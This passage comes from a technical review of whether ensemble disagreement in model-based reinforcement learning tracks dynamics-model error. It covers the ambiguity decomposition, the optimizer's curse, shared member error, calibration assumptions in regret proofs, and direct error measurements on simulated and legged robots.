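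EfficientTDMPC reached BMPC's final performance with 57% fewer real steps across 42 tasks from HumanoidBench and the DeepMind Control Suite, setting a new state of the art in sample efficiency on both benchmarks. Several changes together produced that reduction, but Evers and colleagues report that the ensemble alone can significantly improve sample efficiency. Using more than one dynamics model can therefore still improve returns, even in a leading method of 2026.

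The method can also penalize plans whose estimated returns vary between members. Evers and colleagues apply this penalty only during BMPC's regular replanning from old states, which produces fresh training targets for the policy, and not when the agent acts. The agent never executes the replanned actions, so real outcomes never correct the errors in those plans. They concede that their formula underestimates the variance, because it treats estimates that share a dynamics model or a value network as independent.

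Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues (2026), in *WIMLE*, keep MBPO's overall design but change the type of model. They argue that a Gaussian network averages over distinct outcomes. If a robot's foot either slips or holds, the network's mean lies between the two, at a state that never occurs. Every member of a Gaussian ensemble would make much the same mistake, so the disagreement between their means could stay small. Each member of WIMLE's ensemble is a generative network that can produce either outcome.

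Unlike MBPO, WIMLE measures the spread of the predictions and uses it in training. It weights each imagined transition by $1/(\sigma+1)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the predictions, so a transition with $\sigma = 1$ counts half as much as one with no spread. On HumanoidBench, WIMLE solved 8 of 14 tasks, while two strong recent baselines, SimbaV2 and BRO, solved 5 and 4. But $\sigma$ combines disagreement between members with the randomness that each member predicts, so we can't tell from a high return which of the two made the weights useful.

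## Evidence from theory: what disagreement can and cannot reveal

Returns are weak evidence about whether disagreement tracks error, but algebra gives an exact relation between the members' disagreement and their errors for any ensemble and any input. When disagreement is high, the members' average error must be high too, but error can also be high when disagreement is low. Beyond that, how useful disagreement is depends on how much of their error the members share.

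### The ambiguity decomposition

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived this relation. They called an ensemble's disagreement its ambiguity, so people now call the result the ambiguity decomposition. Take a single state and action, and let $y$ be the true next state (or the average next state, if the environment is random). As before, $\mu_i$ is the prediction of member $i$ and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the $K$ predictions. Each member's error is the sum of two parts:

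$$\mu_i - y = (\bar\mu - y) + (\mu_i - \bar\mu)$$

The first part is the error of the ensemble mean, which is the same for every member. The second is the member's own distance from the mean. Squaring both sides and averaging over the members gives

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\|\mu_i-y\|^2 = \|\bar\mu-y\|^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\|\mu_i-\bar\mu\|^2 + \frac{2}{K}(\bar\mu-y)\cdot\sum_{i=1}^{K}(\mu_i-\bar\mu)$$

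The last term is zero, because deviations from an average always add up to zero. The middle term on the right is $V$, the variance of the means. So the members' average squared error equals the squared error of the ensemble mean plus the disagreement:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\|\mu_i-y\|^2 = \|\bar\mu-y\|^2 + V$$

The derivation requires no assumptions about the networks, the data or the training, so the result holds no matter how unfamiliar the input is. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) includes a proof for weighted averages and notes that this form applies only to squared error. The result therefore doesn't carry over directly to a divergence such as $U$.

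Suppose the true next speed of a robot is 1.0 and three ensemble members predict 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6. Their squared errors are 0.16, 0.25 and 0.36, which average 0.2567. The mean prediction, 1.5, has a squared error of 0.25, and the disagreement is $(0.01 + 0 + 0.01)/3 = 0.0067$. Disagreement accounts for less than 3% of the members' average squared error.

Since a squared error cannot be negative, $V$ is never larger than the members' average squared error. When disagreement is high, the members' average error is therefore high too. This matters for ME-TRPO and MBPO, which advance each rollout with a randomly chosen member, but less for a planner that uses the mean prediction, because the mean can be exactly right while the members are far apart. Low disagreement sets no upper limit on the error of the mean or of the members because, as in the earlier example with five members, $V$ doesn't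 depend on the true outcome.

Krogh and Vedelsby warned that low disagreement need not imply low error, and that the members of a strongly biased ensemble will agree even outside the training set. They were still optimistic, because one can compute disagreement for any number of inputs without knowing the true outcomes. When they trained five small networks on a square wave, disagreement and error were strongly, though not perfectly, correlated. They then chose each new training input by taking the one with the most disagreement out of 800 random inputs, and the ensemble learned the wave significantly better than from random examples. But the wave was a simple curve with one input, and the networks had enough capacity to learn it, so there were few sources of shared error.

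*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) shows that the ambiguity decomposition is the bias–variance decomposition of statistics, applied to a fixed set of models. To see what happens when the ensemble grows, one has to average over training runs instead, as *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) does for a panel of forecasters. Assume that no member differs systematically from the others. For a one-dimensional prediction, let each member's error have mean $b$ and variance $\sigma^2$ over training runs, and let the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$. Then

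$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar\mu-y)^2\right] = b^2 + \sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[V] = \sigma^2(1-\rho)\,\frac{K-1}{K}$$

As the number of members grows, the first expression approaches $b^2 + \rho\sigma^2$ and the second approaches $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. The first limit is the error that members share, and none of it appears in the disagreement. A larger ensemble removes more of the error that members don't share and measures that part more precisely, but does not reduce the shared error.

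### What averaging does for an optimised plan

Decision analysts call the overestimation that comes from picking the highest-scoring option the optimizer's curse. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that it affects even unbiased estimates. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and its true value is at most that of the truly best option. The overestimate for the chosen option is therefore at least as large as the estimation error for the truly best one, which is zero on average.

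The effect grows with the number of options. Ben-Haim reproduces calculations by Smith and Winkler for options of equal value whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The expected overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. The same calculation gives about 3.24 for 1,000 options, which is the source of the earlier figure of 13.2 for plans worth 10.

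Now let an ensemble of $K$ members score each plan, and use the average score. If each member's scoring error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two members for the same plan have correlation $\rho$, the average has error variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

The expected overestimate of the best-scoring plan is 3.24 times the square root of this. With $\sigma = 1$ and 1,000 equally good plans, the results are:

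| Correlation between members | One model | Five models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 1.45 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.24 | 2.51 | 2.29 |
| 0.9 | 3.24 | 3.11 | 3.08 |

Five models remove more than half of the overestimate if their errors are independent, but only 4% if their errors have a correlation of 0.9. At that correlation, adding more models would hardly help.

The table is illustrative and doesn't describe any real agent. In practice, many candidate plans pass through similar states, so one model's errors for different plans are correlated too. This correlation weakens the curse, as Smith and Winkler also pointed out, because an error that shifts every score equally doesn't affect which plan wins and is as likely to lower the winner's score as to raise it. However, planners such as PETS move their search towards high scores, so they can find favourable errors that random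 sampling would miss.

### When disagreement carries information about error

Averaging uses the members' predictions but not their disagreement. Under the simplest assumptions, an agent can't do better than averaging by trusting the plans on which the members agree.

Suppose that on every input, member $i$ has the error $c + d_i$, where $c$ is common to all members and $d_i$ is its own. Let all of these be independent Gaussian variables with mean zero, and let their variances be the same for every input. The ensemble mean has the error $c + \bar d$, where $\bar d$ is the average of the $d_i$. Disagreement depends only on the differences $d_i - \bar d$. These are unrelated to $c$, and they are also uncorrelated with $\bar d$, because

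$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar d,\; d_i - \bar d) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(d_i)}{K} - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(d_i)}{K} = 0$$

Jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so the error of the mean is independent of the disagreement, even if the members share no error. A large error is as likely on an input where the five members nearly coincide as on one where they are far apart.

This is also an illustration, and its assumption of equal variances fails in practice. Errors are usually small near the data and larger elsewhere, so high disagreement suggests that the input is of a kind on which errors tend to be large. But disagreement is noisy when the ensemble is small. With five members and a one-dimensional prediction, chance alone makes the 95th percentile of $V$ about 13 times the 5th percentile among inputs whose errors all have the same variance. A single value of $V$ can therefore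 reliably indicate only large differences in the size of the error.

Suppose a planner chooses between 900 familiar plans, each worth 10, and 100 unfamiliar plans, each worth 8. It scores each plan with five models, whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 on familiar plans and 2 on unfamiliar ones, with a correlation of 0.9 between models. The highest average score will be about 10.3 among the familiar plans and 12.8 among the unfamiliar ones, so a planner that relies on the average picks an unfamiliar plan and gets 8. Disagreement adds useful information here. The standard deviation across the five models' scores is roughly 0.57 on unfamiliar plans and 0.03 on familiar ones, a ratio of about 20, so it separates the two groups very well despite the high correlation.

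The size of the disagreement is much less useful here than the ranking. Subtracting the members' standard deviation from each score would lower the best unfamiliar plan's score only to about 12.3, so the planner would still pick it. The penalty would have to be several times as large. The right multiple depends on $\rho$, which one can estimate only by comparing predictions with real outcomes.

The ranking is correct in this example because $\rho$ is the same for both groups, but $\rho$ can vary between inputs. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.99 on one input, and a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.5 on another. The expected disagreement of five members is then 0.032 on the first and 0.1 on the second, so the input with the larger errors has the smaller disagreement. The accuracy of the ranking off-distribution therefore depends on whether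 the shared fraction of the error stays roughly constant there, which can't be determined from theory.

### Why members make the same mistakes

The most obvious cause of shared error is that every member learns from the same limited data, including the same unlucky samples. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, distinguish two sources of variation in a trained network: the training procedure, such as initial weights and data order, and the data set that happened to be collected. An ensemble whose members all train on the full data set varies only the training procedure. To measure the variation due to the data, they drew 20 separate data sets from the same artificial source and trained ten networks on each. An ordinary ensemble of ten networks missed this variation and so underestimated the total.

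Members also share an architecture and a training method, so they tend to favour the same kinds of functions. Jiménez and colleagues used a curve that oscillates steeply on the left, with almost no noise, and is smooth but noisy on the right. Regularisation, which steers training towards simpler functions, kept the networks from learning the steep part. The members made similar errors there, so their disagreement was low, and they predicted a lot of noise where there was hardly any. This lowers measures such as $U$ in two ways, because the members' means are too close together and the inflated variances reduce the weight given to the remaining gap.

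Limited capacity has a similar effect, and more data does not remove it. *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (Abbas, Sokota and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "model inadequacy" for cases where the model cannot represent the true dynamics. Suppose the true function is $y = x^2$ and every ensemble member can only fit a straight line. Given unlimited data spread evenly between 0 and 1, they all learn the line $y = x - 1/6$. At $x = 3$ they all predict 2.83, so their disagreement is zero even though the true value is 9.

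The inputs can also lack information needed for prediction. A single still image of a ball doesn't show which way the ball is moving, and a model can't predict how fast a robot will brake without data on what it is carrying. Since all members lack the same information, they all learn the same average outcome over cases with identical inputs. A probabilistic member may treat the remaining variation as aleatoric, although a better sensor would remove it.

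Finally, some ensembles save computation by using one large common network with a small output layer, or head, for each member. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examined a model of a walking robot in which each member shared 89% of its parameters with all the others. If the common part discards a piece of information, no head can recover it, so the heads can't disagree about it.

### More varied members

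If ensembles fail because their members are too similar, making the members differ more might help. Krogh and Vedelsby suggested doing this with networks of different shapes, entirely different kinds of predictor, or different training sets. They tested different training sets on the square wave by withholding a different 40 of the 200 examples from each network. The ensemble did only as well as when every network trained on all the data. The same method helped in some other set-ups and did harm in others.

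The ambiguity decomposition implies that if a change to the members raises $V$ and leaves the error of their mean unchanged, the members' average squared error rises by the same amount. A planner that uses the mean loses no accuracy. But an algorithm that advances its rollouts with one random member at a time, which was the most robust rule in ME-TRPO's tests, gets less accurate rollouts along with a better warning of model error.

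Bootstrapping addresses the problem of shared data by imitating some of the variation that would come from collecting different data. But a resample contains only transitions that the agent has already experienced, so if the robot has never stepped on gravel, no resample will include steps on gravel. In the experiments by Jiménez and colleagues, bootstrapped ensembles still underestimated the total variation.

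Randomised prior functions, which Osband and colleagues introduced in 2018, aim directly at regions without data. As Abbas and colleagues describe the method, each member's prediction is the sum of two networks:

$$f_i(s,a) = g_i(s,a) + p_i(s,a)$$

The network $p_i$ has fixed random weights, and only $g_i$ learns. Where there is data, training makes $g_i$ compensate for $p_i$ so that their sum fits the observed outcomes. Elsewhere, training doesn't make $g_i$ compensate, so each member tends to keep some of the random shape of its own $p_i$, and the members disagree. An ordinary ensemble lacks this source of disagreement away from the data. For linear models with Gaussian noise, the method is equivalent to exact Bayesian inference, so the members are samples from the posterior distribution over functions.

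With randomised priors, the size of the disagreement far from the data depends on the random functions the designer chose in advance. If those functions vary by about 1, the members will differ by about 1 there, whether the model's error is 0.1 or 10. Randomised priors can therefore make disagreement more likely to rise on unfamiliar inputs, but they can't make it match an error that nobody has observed.

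Making ensemble members more varied doesn't expose every error they share. It can't supply an input that all of them lack, and it doesn't help if the environment changes after training. Different random weights or data samples don't help if every member is too small to represent the dynamics. In a regression test by Abbas and colleagues, even combining randomised priors with bootstrapping missed errors of this sort. Using different architectures helps only if at least some of them can represent what the others can't. Giving each member its own layers removes shared layers as a cause of error, but it requires training several full networks.

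To detect error caused by limited model capacity, Abbas and colleagues propose using the variance that a probabilistic network predicts instead of ensemble disagreement. A network that can't fit a complicated curve can reduce its loss by treating the misfit as noise, so its predicted variance tends to be high where it is wrong. Jiménez and colleagues criticise this behaviour because it makes aleatoric uncertainty look larger than it is. Whether it is a problem depends on how the agent uses the variance. An agent trying to avoid bad predictions has reason to consider both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, as WIMLE does when it weights transitions by the combined spread. But an agent that seeks out disagreement to learn from it should exclude predicted noise, so it will overlook what its models are too small to learn. The predicted variance is unreliable for either purpose outside the training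 distribution.

### Calibration as a test and as an assumption

Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating an estimate of epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound and checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, is more hopeful about classifiers that predict the probability of an outcome. Hoarau groups together all inputs that receive the same set of predictions from the members, and calls the ensemble epistemically calibrated if, within each group, the average squared distance between the members' predictions and the true frequency of the outcome equals the variance of those predictions.

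By the ambiguity decomposition, this equality holds only if the ensemble mean matches the true frequency in each group. Epistemic calibration therefore means that shared error averages to zero within each group, though this can happen because errors in opposite directions cancel. Jiménez and colleagues argue that shared error in general prevents a complete estimate of uncertainty, and Hoarau adds that an ensemble can still be trusted locally where it meets this condition. Testing this condition requires real outcomes, which an agent does not yet have for the unfamiliar states its planner proposes.

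Much of the theory of exploration assumes a stronger kind of calibration from the start. In *Hallucinated-UCRL*, or H-UCRL, an algorithm that Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, introduced, the agent is deliberately optimistic. The model gives a prediction $\mu_t(s,a)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_t(s,a)$ after $t$ episodes. The agent considers every dynamics function $\tilde f$ that stays within $\beta_t$ times the uncertainty of the prediction, and looks for the policy and the function that together give the highest return:

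$$\tilde f(s,a) = \mu_t(s,a) + \beta_t\,\sigma_t(s,a)\,\eta(s,a), \qquad -1 \le \eta(s,a) \le 1$$

In effect, the planner gets an extra set of imaginary controls $\eta$ that push each predicted state in the most favourable direction the uncertainty allows. This resembles model exploitation, but it helps the agent learn. If the agent achieves the predicted return, it has found a good policy. Otherwise, it has collected data where its model was uncertain, which reduces that uncertainty.

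The theory measures success by regret, the total over all episodes of the gap between the best possible return and the return the agent actually got. If regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the average gap shrinks to zero. The proof rests on the assumption that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|f(s,a) - \mu_t(s,a)| \le \beta_t\,\sigma_t(s,a)$$

for the true dynamics $f$, in every component of the state, for all states and actions and at all times at once. The true dynamics are then among the functions the agent considers, so its optimistic return is at least as high as the best return that is really possible. The regret of an episode can't exceed the gap between the optimistic return and the real one, and the uncertainty along the path the agent actually took limits that gap. What remains is to show that the uncertainty shrinks fast enough as data comes in. For $T$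 episodes of $H$ steps, Curi and colleagues obtain

$$R_T \le \mathcal{O}\left(L_\sigma^{H}\,\beta_{T-1}^{H}\sqrt{T H^3 I_T}\right)$$

where $L_\sigma$ limits how quickly the estimated uncertainty can change between neighbouring inputs, and $I_T$ measures how much uncertainty the model can still have after the worst possible choice of data.

In the earlier example, the true speed was 1.0, the mean prediction was 1.5 and the standard deviation of the predictions was 0.082, so the assumption requires $\beta$ to be at least 6.1. If all three members had predicted 1.5, the estimated uncertainty would be zero and no value of $\beta$ would satisfy the assumption. One such input is enough to break it. Choosing a very large $\beta$ to be safe also makes the bound much larger, because the bound contains $\beta$ to the power of $H$. With $H = 50$ steps per episode, doubling $\beta$ multiplies the bound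 by about $10^{15}$.

The best-known models that satisfy the assumption are Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process predicts an outcome from similar past inputs, using a formula called a kernel to define similarity. Common kernels are built so that uncertainty rises as an input moves away from the data. The proof still requires the true dynamics to be about as smooth as the kernel implies. No such result exists for neural networks. Curi and colleagues state that these networks are not calibrated in general but can be recalibrated by adjusting the predicted uncertainty until it fits real outcomes. Recalibration can correct the scale of the uncertainty on inputs like those in the recalibration data, but it can't establish a bound that holds for every state and action, including those the agent has never tried. Rescaling also leaves an uncertainty of zero unchanged.

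Curi and colleagues nevertheless use ensembles of five probabilistic networks in their experiments. H-UCRL performed well, while Thompson sampling, which picks one model at random and trusts it for a whole episode, did worse. They take this as a sign that the ensemble's uncertainty is adequate for single steps, though not for whole trajectories. Because they infer this from returns, their evidence has the same weaknesses as the ablations. More direct evidence from Singh suggests otherwise for at least one robot model, where every ensemble tested had a larger one-step error than its disagreement implied.

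Later work has simplified the algorithms but still assumes calibration. In *SOMBRL*, Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) add a multiple of the uncertainty to the reward instead of searching over dynamics functions. They prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes for Gaussian processes, and for other models only if these are well calibrated. They also bound how far the real return can differ from the predicted one, and so suggest using the bound in safe and offline reinforcement learning too. An algorithm that subtracts disagreement from the reward also needs calibration to guarantee a minimum return. The regret proofs in *Sample-efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL* (2025), *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), and Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh's *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*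 (2026) assume calibration as well. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh add that without it, epistemic uncertainty "does not provably guide exploration".

When ensemble members share an error, the consequences for an online agent depend on the error's direction. If all members overrate an action, the agent tries it, and the models can learn from the real outcome if they have the capacity and inputs to do so. The bad trial itself may be serious on a physical machine. If all members wrongly agree that an action is poor, even an optimistic agent has no estimated uncertainty to justify trying it, so it may never collect the data that would show the mistake.

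## Direct measurements in models of physical state

An experimenter can measure model error directly by starting the model and the real system, or a simulator of it, from the same state, applying the same action, and comparing the outcomes. This is easiest when the model predicts positions and velocities, since the simulator computes the same quantities. Comparing the measured errors with the ensemble's disagreement shows how well disagreement ranks them in practice, which depends on how much of their error the ensemble members share.

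### Models too small for their environment

Abbas and colleagues began with the curve $y = x + \sin(4x) + \sin(13x)$. They trained ensembles on 5,000 examples with $x$ between −1 and 2, and varied capacity by using three networks: three layers of 64 units, one layer of 2,048 units, and one layer of 64. With the largest network, the ensemble fitted the curve well and its members disagreed outside the training range, as intended. The two smaller networks could not fit the whole curve, and ensemble variance did not reliably show where they were wrong inside the training range. With so much data, there was little doubt about which parameters fitted best, so the members learned similar imperfect fits. For models of physical state, *Biased Dreams* (2026) likewise treats agreement as a sign of a reliable model only if the model has enough capacity.

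A variance that the network learns to predict did better. The training loss for one example is

$$L = \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2(x)$$

For a given mean prediction $\mu(x)$, the average loss is lowest when $\sigma^2(x)$ equals the average squared error at $x$, so the network treats a poor fit as noise. In the earlier example, every member fits the line $y = x - 1/6$ to the curve $y = x^2$. At $x = 0$ the disagreement is zero, but the squared error is $1/36$, or about 0.028, which is also the variance that minimises the loss there. Learned variance can therefore reveal a lack of capacity that disagreement misses. Outside the training range, learned variance is unreliable and ensemble disagreement is the better signal, since it can reveal a lack of data.

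Abbas and colleagues then tested both on Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum that the agent has to swing upwards. The agent learned state values partly from short rollouts in a dynamics model. When the model had only 16 or 4 hidden units, the rollouts seriously harmed learning. Giving less weight to rollouts with high learned variance prevented this harm, and the agent learned faster than one without a model. When the rollouts were weighted by ensemble variance instead, the agent with a 4-unit model did about as well early in training, but its performance later collapsed. Abbas and colleagues think the likely reason is that the ensemble members converged to similar, incorrect parameters.

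They also measured how well uncertainty estimates correlated with true error while an agent was learning online, which few studies do. The ensemble had 20 probabilistic networks of 4 hidden units each. At every time step, they took a batch of recorded transitions and compared the ensemble's squared error with its disagreement, its learned variance, and the variance of the whole mixture, which combines the two. Disagreement became a worse indicator of error as training went on, and learned variance became a better one. The combined variance correlated most strongly with error throughout.

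A network with 4 hidden units is an extreme case, meant to imitate a larger network in a much harder environment. The models also trained on the recorded transitions, so this test doesn't show how well the three measures rank errors in states that arise only during planning.

### Errors along imagined rollouts

Lu and colleagues did test such states, using ensembles of seven probabilistic networks trained on D4RL datasets for two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. They trained policies in each model for 500 iterations from four random seeds, then replayed the rollouts of the five most exploitative policies in the simulator. Once the researchers had clipped extreme values, the simulator accepted almost any imagined state and action.

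The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between each measure and the squared error of the predicted next state. "Other data" means recordings from the same robot under different policies.

| Measure | HalfCheetah, other data | HalfCheetah, rollouts | Hopper, other data | Hopper, rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the whole mixture | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest distance between two members' means ($M$) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
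| Largest variance any member predicts | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the log-likelihoods that members give a sampled next state | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence between one member and the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The spread of the whole mixture followed the error most closely, and it made little difference whether Lu and colleagues used its variance or its standard deviation. This spread includes the noise that each member predicts. The simulator is deterministic, so none of that noise is real, but it can still indicate a poor fit, as it did on Acrobot. The measure $M$, which uses only the distances between the members' means, did almost as well, so disagreement alone ranks errors fairly well in these models.

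The uncertainty measures ranked model errors less well on HalfCheetah when an optimiser had chosen the inputs. The rank correlation for $M$ fell from 0.79 to 0.58, and the others fell too. Lu and colleagues conclude that detecting the errors that matter in practice needs further work. On Hopper the correlations fell little or not at all. Pearson's correlations on the rollouts were lower, at about 0.5 for the three best measures, so the relation between uncertainty and error was far from linear.

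The median error rose with the length of the rollout, but in individual rollouts the error tended to come in spikes, after which the predictions often became accurate again. Lu and colleagues therefore also tested how well each measure identified the 10% of steps with the largest errors. The mixture's standard deviation was higher for a random step in this group than for a random step outside it about 90% of the time. For the worst 1% of steps, the figure was 93%. Because such steps are so rare, most flagged steps would still be false alarms. Averaged over different alarm thresholds, only about a quarter of the flagged steps were among the worst 1%.

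The test was repeated with the steps furthest from any point in the training data. The mixture's standard deviation identified the furthest 10% less well, at 79% compared with 90% in the earlier test. In one Hopper rollout, some predictions were wrong on inputs that closely resembled the training data, and others were accurate on inputs that did not. Ensemble uncertainty therefore followed dynamics error more closely than distribution shift. This helps an agent, because it can use accurate predictions in unfamiliar states, but it also means that low uncertainty is not good evidence that an input is familiar.

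Adding ensemble members raised the correlations on some datasets and lowered them on others, and sometimes the rank correlation rose while the Pearson correlation fell.

All of these datasets were fixed in advance. An online agent starts with very little data, keeps collecting more, and retrains its models on the outcomes of its own mistakes. The correlations therefore don't show how well disagreement ranks errors early in learning, or which errors remain after many rounds of correction. Lu and colleagues suggest that the divergence in the last row of the table did so badly here because it was designed for online learning with far less data.

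The policies in this test also did not account for uncertainty. Penalising disagreement during training would have steered them towards errors that the ensemble members share, which could have lowered the correlation on the resulting rollouts.

### A five-member ensemble for a walking robot

Disagreement can have a high rank correlation with error and still be a very poor estimate of its size. The clearest example is RWM-U, a model of the four-legged robot ANYmal D, which Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) introduced as RWM-O in *Offline Robotic World Model*. A recurrent trunk summarises the last 32 states and actions, recorded at 50 per second, in one vector. From this vector, five heads each predict a Gaussian for the next state. To predict further ahead, the model feeds the average of the five means back into the trunk as the next state. Li and colleagues plotted disagreement and error along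 a rollout and reported that disagreement "closely follows the trend of the prediction error", but they gave no correlation coefficient.

Singh tested the released model and rebuilt it from the published description. The released data contains ten 20-second recordings, which yield 20 separate trajectories of 400 steps.

#### Ranking

Over the first 100 predicted steps, the rank correlation between the released model's disagreement and its error was 0.90. Some correlation would arise in any rollout where both quantities grow with time, so Singh compared disagreement, as a predictor of error, with the number of steps predicted so far, which needs no ensemble. Disagreement ranked the errors better at every length from 8 steps upwards. In a test on 70 shorter trajectories, it also did better than the size of the change that the model predicts at each step. Over 368 steps, the linear correlation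 was 0.61, or 0.42 after Singh removed the effects of how far ahead the prediction was and each trajectory's overall difficulty.

#### Scale

One-sigma coverage is the share of true values that lie within one predicted standard deviation of the prediction. If the errors are Gaussian and the standard deviations are right, coverage is 68% and the average error is 0.8 times the average standard deviation. Singh used the standard deviation of the five means as the predicted standard deviation and got the results below. Each row covers all steps up to the given length.

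| Steps predicted | Average error divided by average disagreement | One-sigma coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 16% |
| 8 | 15.1 | 10% |
| 32 | 22.6 | 7% |
| 100 | 33.4 | 4.6% |
| 368 | 34.4 | 3.6% |

Disagreement is too small even at the first step, when the input is a real state and no error has accumulated. Shared error can explain this. Singh divided the mean squared error at one step by the value implied by the disagreement. The ratio was 174 for the released model, 7.6 for rebuilt ensembles with a shared trunk, and 2.6 for five networks trained separately. Under the simple assumptions used earlier, with no systematic error and the same correlation between all members, these ratios would correspond to correlations of roughly 0.99, 0.9 and 0.7. The last two ratios are rough because they come from only four trajectories.

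#### The shared trunk

The shared trunk is one reason for the similar errors, since the heads can't disagree about information the trunk has discarded. On 20 held-out trajectories, separately trained networks reduced the ratio of error to disagreement at 100 steps by a factor of 1.8. But separate networks also have more parameters in total, 3.5 times as many in the main comparison. When Singh matched the sizes, there was too little data to confirm a gain, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from removing the shared trunk.

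#### Feeding back the average

The other main cause is how the model produces its rollouts. Suppose five members overestimate the robot's forward movement by 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 millimetres per step. Their average is 2 millimetres too high, with a standard deviation of 1.4 millimetres. If every member receives the average position as its next input, the average is 200 millimetres off after 100 steps, but the standard deviation is still only 1.4 millimetres because all the members made their last prediction from the same position. If each member continues from its own predictions, the standard deviation after 100 steps is 141 millimetres, which is close to the size of the error.

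When Singh rolled out the released model's members separately, one-sigma coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. It remained well below 68% because separate rollouts do not reveal error that all members share. If all five members in the example overestimated by a further 5 millimetres per step, the average would be 700 millimetres off, but the standard deviation would still be 141 millimetres. The rebuilt ensembles reached 42% with a shared trunk and 48% with three separately trained members, again on 20 unseen trajectories.

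The 4.6% figure comes from the released code's procedure for evaluating predictions. When the same code trains a policy, it advances each imagined rollout with a single ensemble member, and Singh did not test those rollouts. A penalty on each imagined step also needs to reflect only that step's error, not accumulated error, so the 16% coverage at the first step is the more relevant failure. A larger penalty weight could correct the shortfall if it were the same for all inputs.

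#### A learned variance that collapses

The results on Acrobot suggest adding the learned variance to the disagreement, but this would not help here. The variance that RWM-U's heads predict is almost zero, and at one step the average error is more than 1,800 times the predicted standard deviation. Li and colleagues took the low values to mean that the environment has little randomness. Singh traced them to the training loss in the released code, which draws a sample from the predicted Gaussian and squares its distance from the true value $y$. On average this equals

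$$(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2$$

which is lowest at $\sigma = 0$, however wrong the mean is. On artificial data with known noise, the heads predicted a standard deviation 22 times too small with this loss, and about the right level with the likelihood loss that Abbas's experiments used. The fault is therefore in one line of the method and is easy to correct.

#### Rescaling

Singh also tried multiplying the disagreement by a constant, but no single constant worked at every rollout length. Restoring 68% coverage took a factor of 6.6 at one step and 42 over 368 steps. With a separate factor for each length, fitted on nine recordings and tested on the tenth, the released model's one-sigma coverage came within ten percentage points of the target at every length. Two-sigma coverage at 100 steps reached only 84%, rather than the 95% expected for Gaussian errors, because very large errors were too common.

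On recordings that the rebuilt models were not trained on, the rescaled coverage at 100 steps averaged 67%. But Singh found that only 72 of 180 individual combinations of factor, recording and length were well calibrated; overestimates and underestimates had cancelled out in the average.

#### How far the results reach

These results come from one robot with one gait on flat ground, and from a dataset 0.13% the size of the one the original method trains on. Singh did not train a policy, so nobody knows how much the poor scale would harm one. There is also no record of which data the released model was trained on, so the 0.90 and the 4.6% may both have been measured on training data. On unseen recordings, disagreement in the rebuilt models still ranked errors better than the step number did at all four lengths tested.

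The test also used the recorded actions. Unlike in the HalfCheetah rollouts, where the correlation for $M$ was 0.58, no optimiser had searched the model for actions with favourable errors. The figure of 0.90 therefore doesn't show that disagreement would rank errors equally well during policy training.

### Recalibration

The usual remedy for a poor scale is recalibration. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added it to the online loop. Let $F_{s,a}(y)$ be the probability that the model gives to the next state being at most $y$, for one component of the state. After each round of data collection, the procedure is:

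1. Set aside some of the recorded transitions and train the model on the rest.
2. For each transition set aside, compute $F_{s,a}(s')$, the probability the model gave to values no higher than the one that occurred.
3. For each probability $p$ between 0 and 1, find the fraction of these transitions for which $F_{s,a}(s') \le p$.
4. Fit a curve $R(p)$ to these fractions and replace every prediction $F_{s,a}$ with $R(F_{s,a})$.

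If 25% of the outcomes fall below the model's predicted 10th percentile, then $R(0.1) = 0.25$, and the adjusted prediction assigns a 25% probability to values below that level.

Malik and colleagues applied recalibration to a version of PETS that merges its members' predictions into a single Gaussian at each step. On HalfCheetah, the recalibrated version came close to the best possible performance after about 180,000 time steps, half the data the leading method needed. On two other tasks, it did at least as well as the version without recalibration. The learning curves, like those in the PETS paper, show the best reward so far, so they would hide later collapses. Malik and colleagues also plotted predictions against outcomes for one component of the cart-pole model, where recalibration made the one-step predictions more accurate and better calibrated, especially in the early trials. This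 is direct evidence from online training that recalibration can correct the scale.

It can't correct a wrong ranking, because the same curve $R$ applies to every input. If the original prediction is a Gaussian with mean $\mu(s,a)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(s,a)$, the adjusted prediction reaches probability $p$ at

$$y_p(s,a) = \mu(s,a)+\sigma(s,a)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(R^{-1}(p)\right)$$

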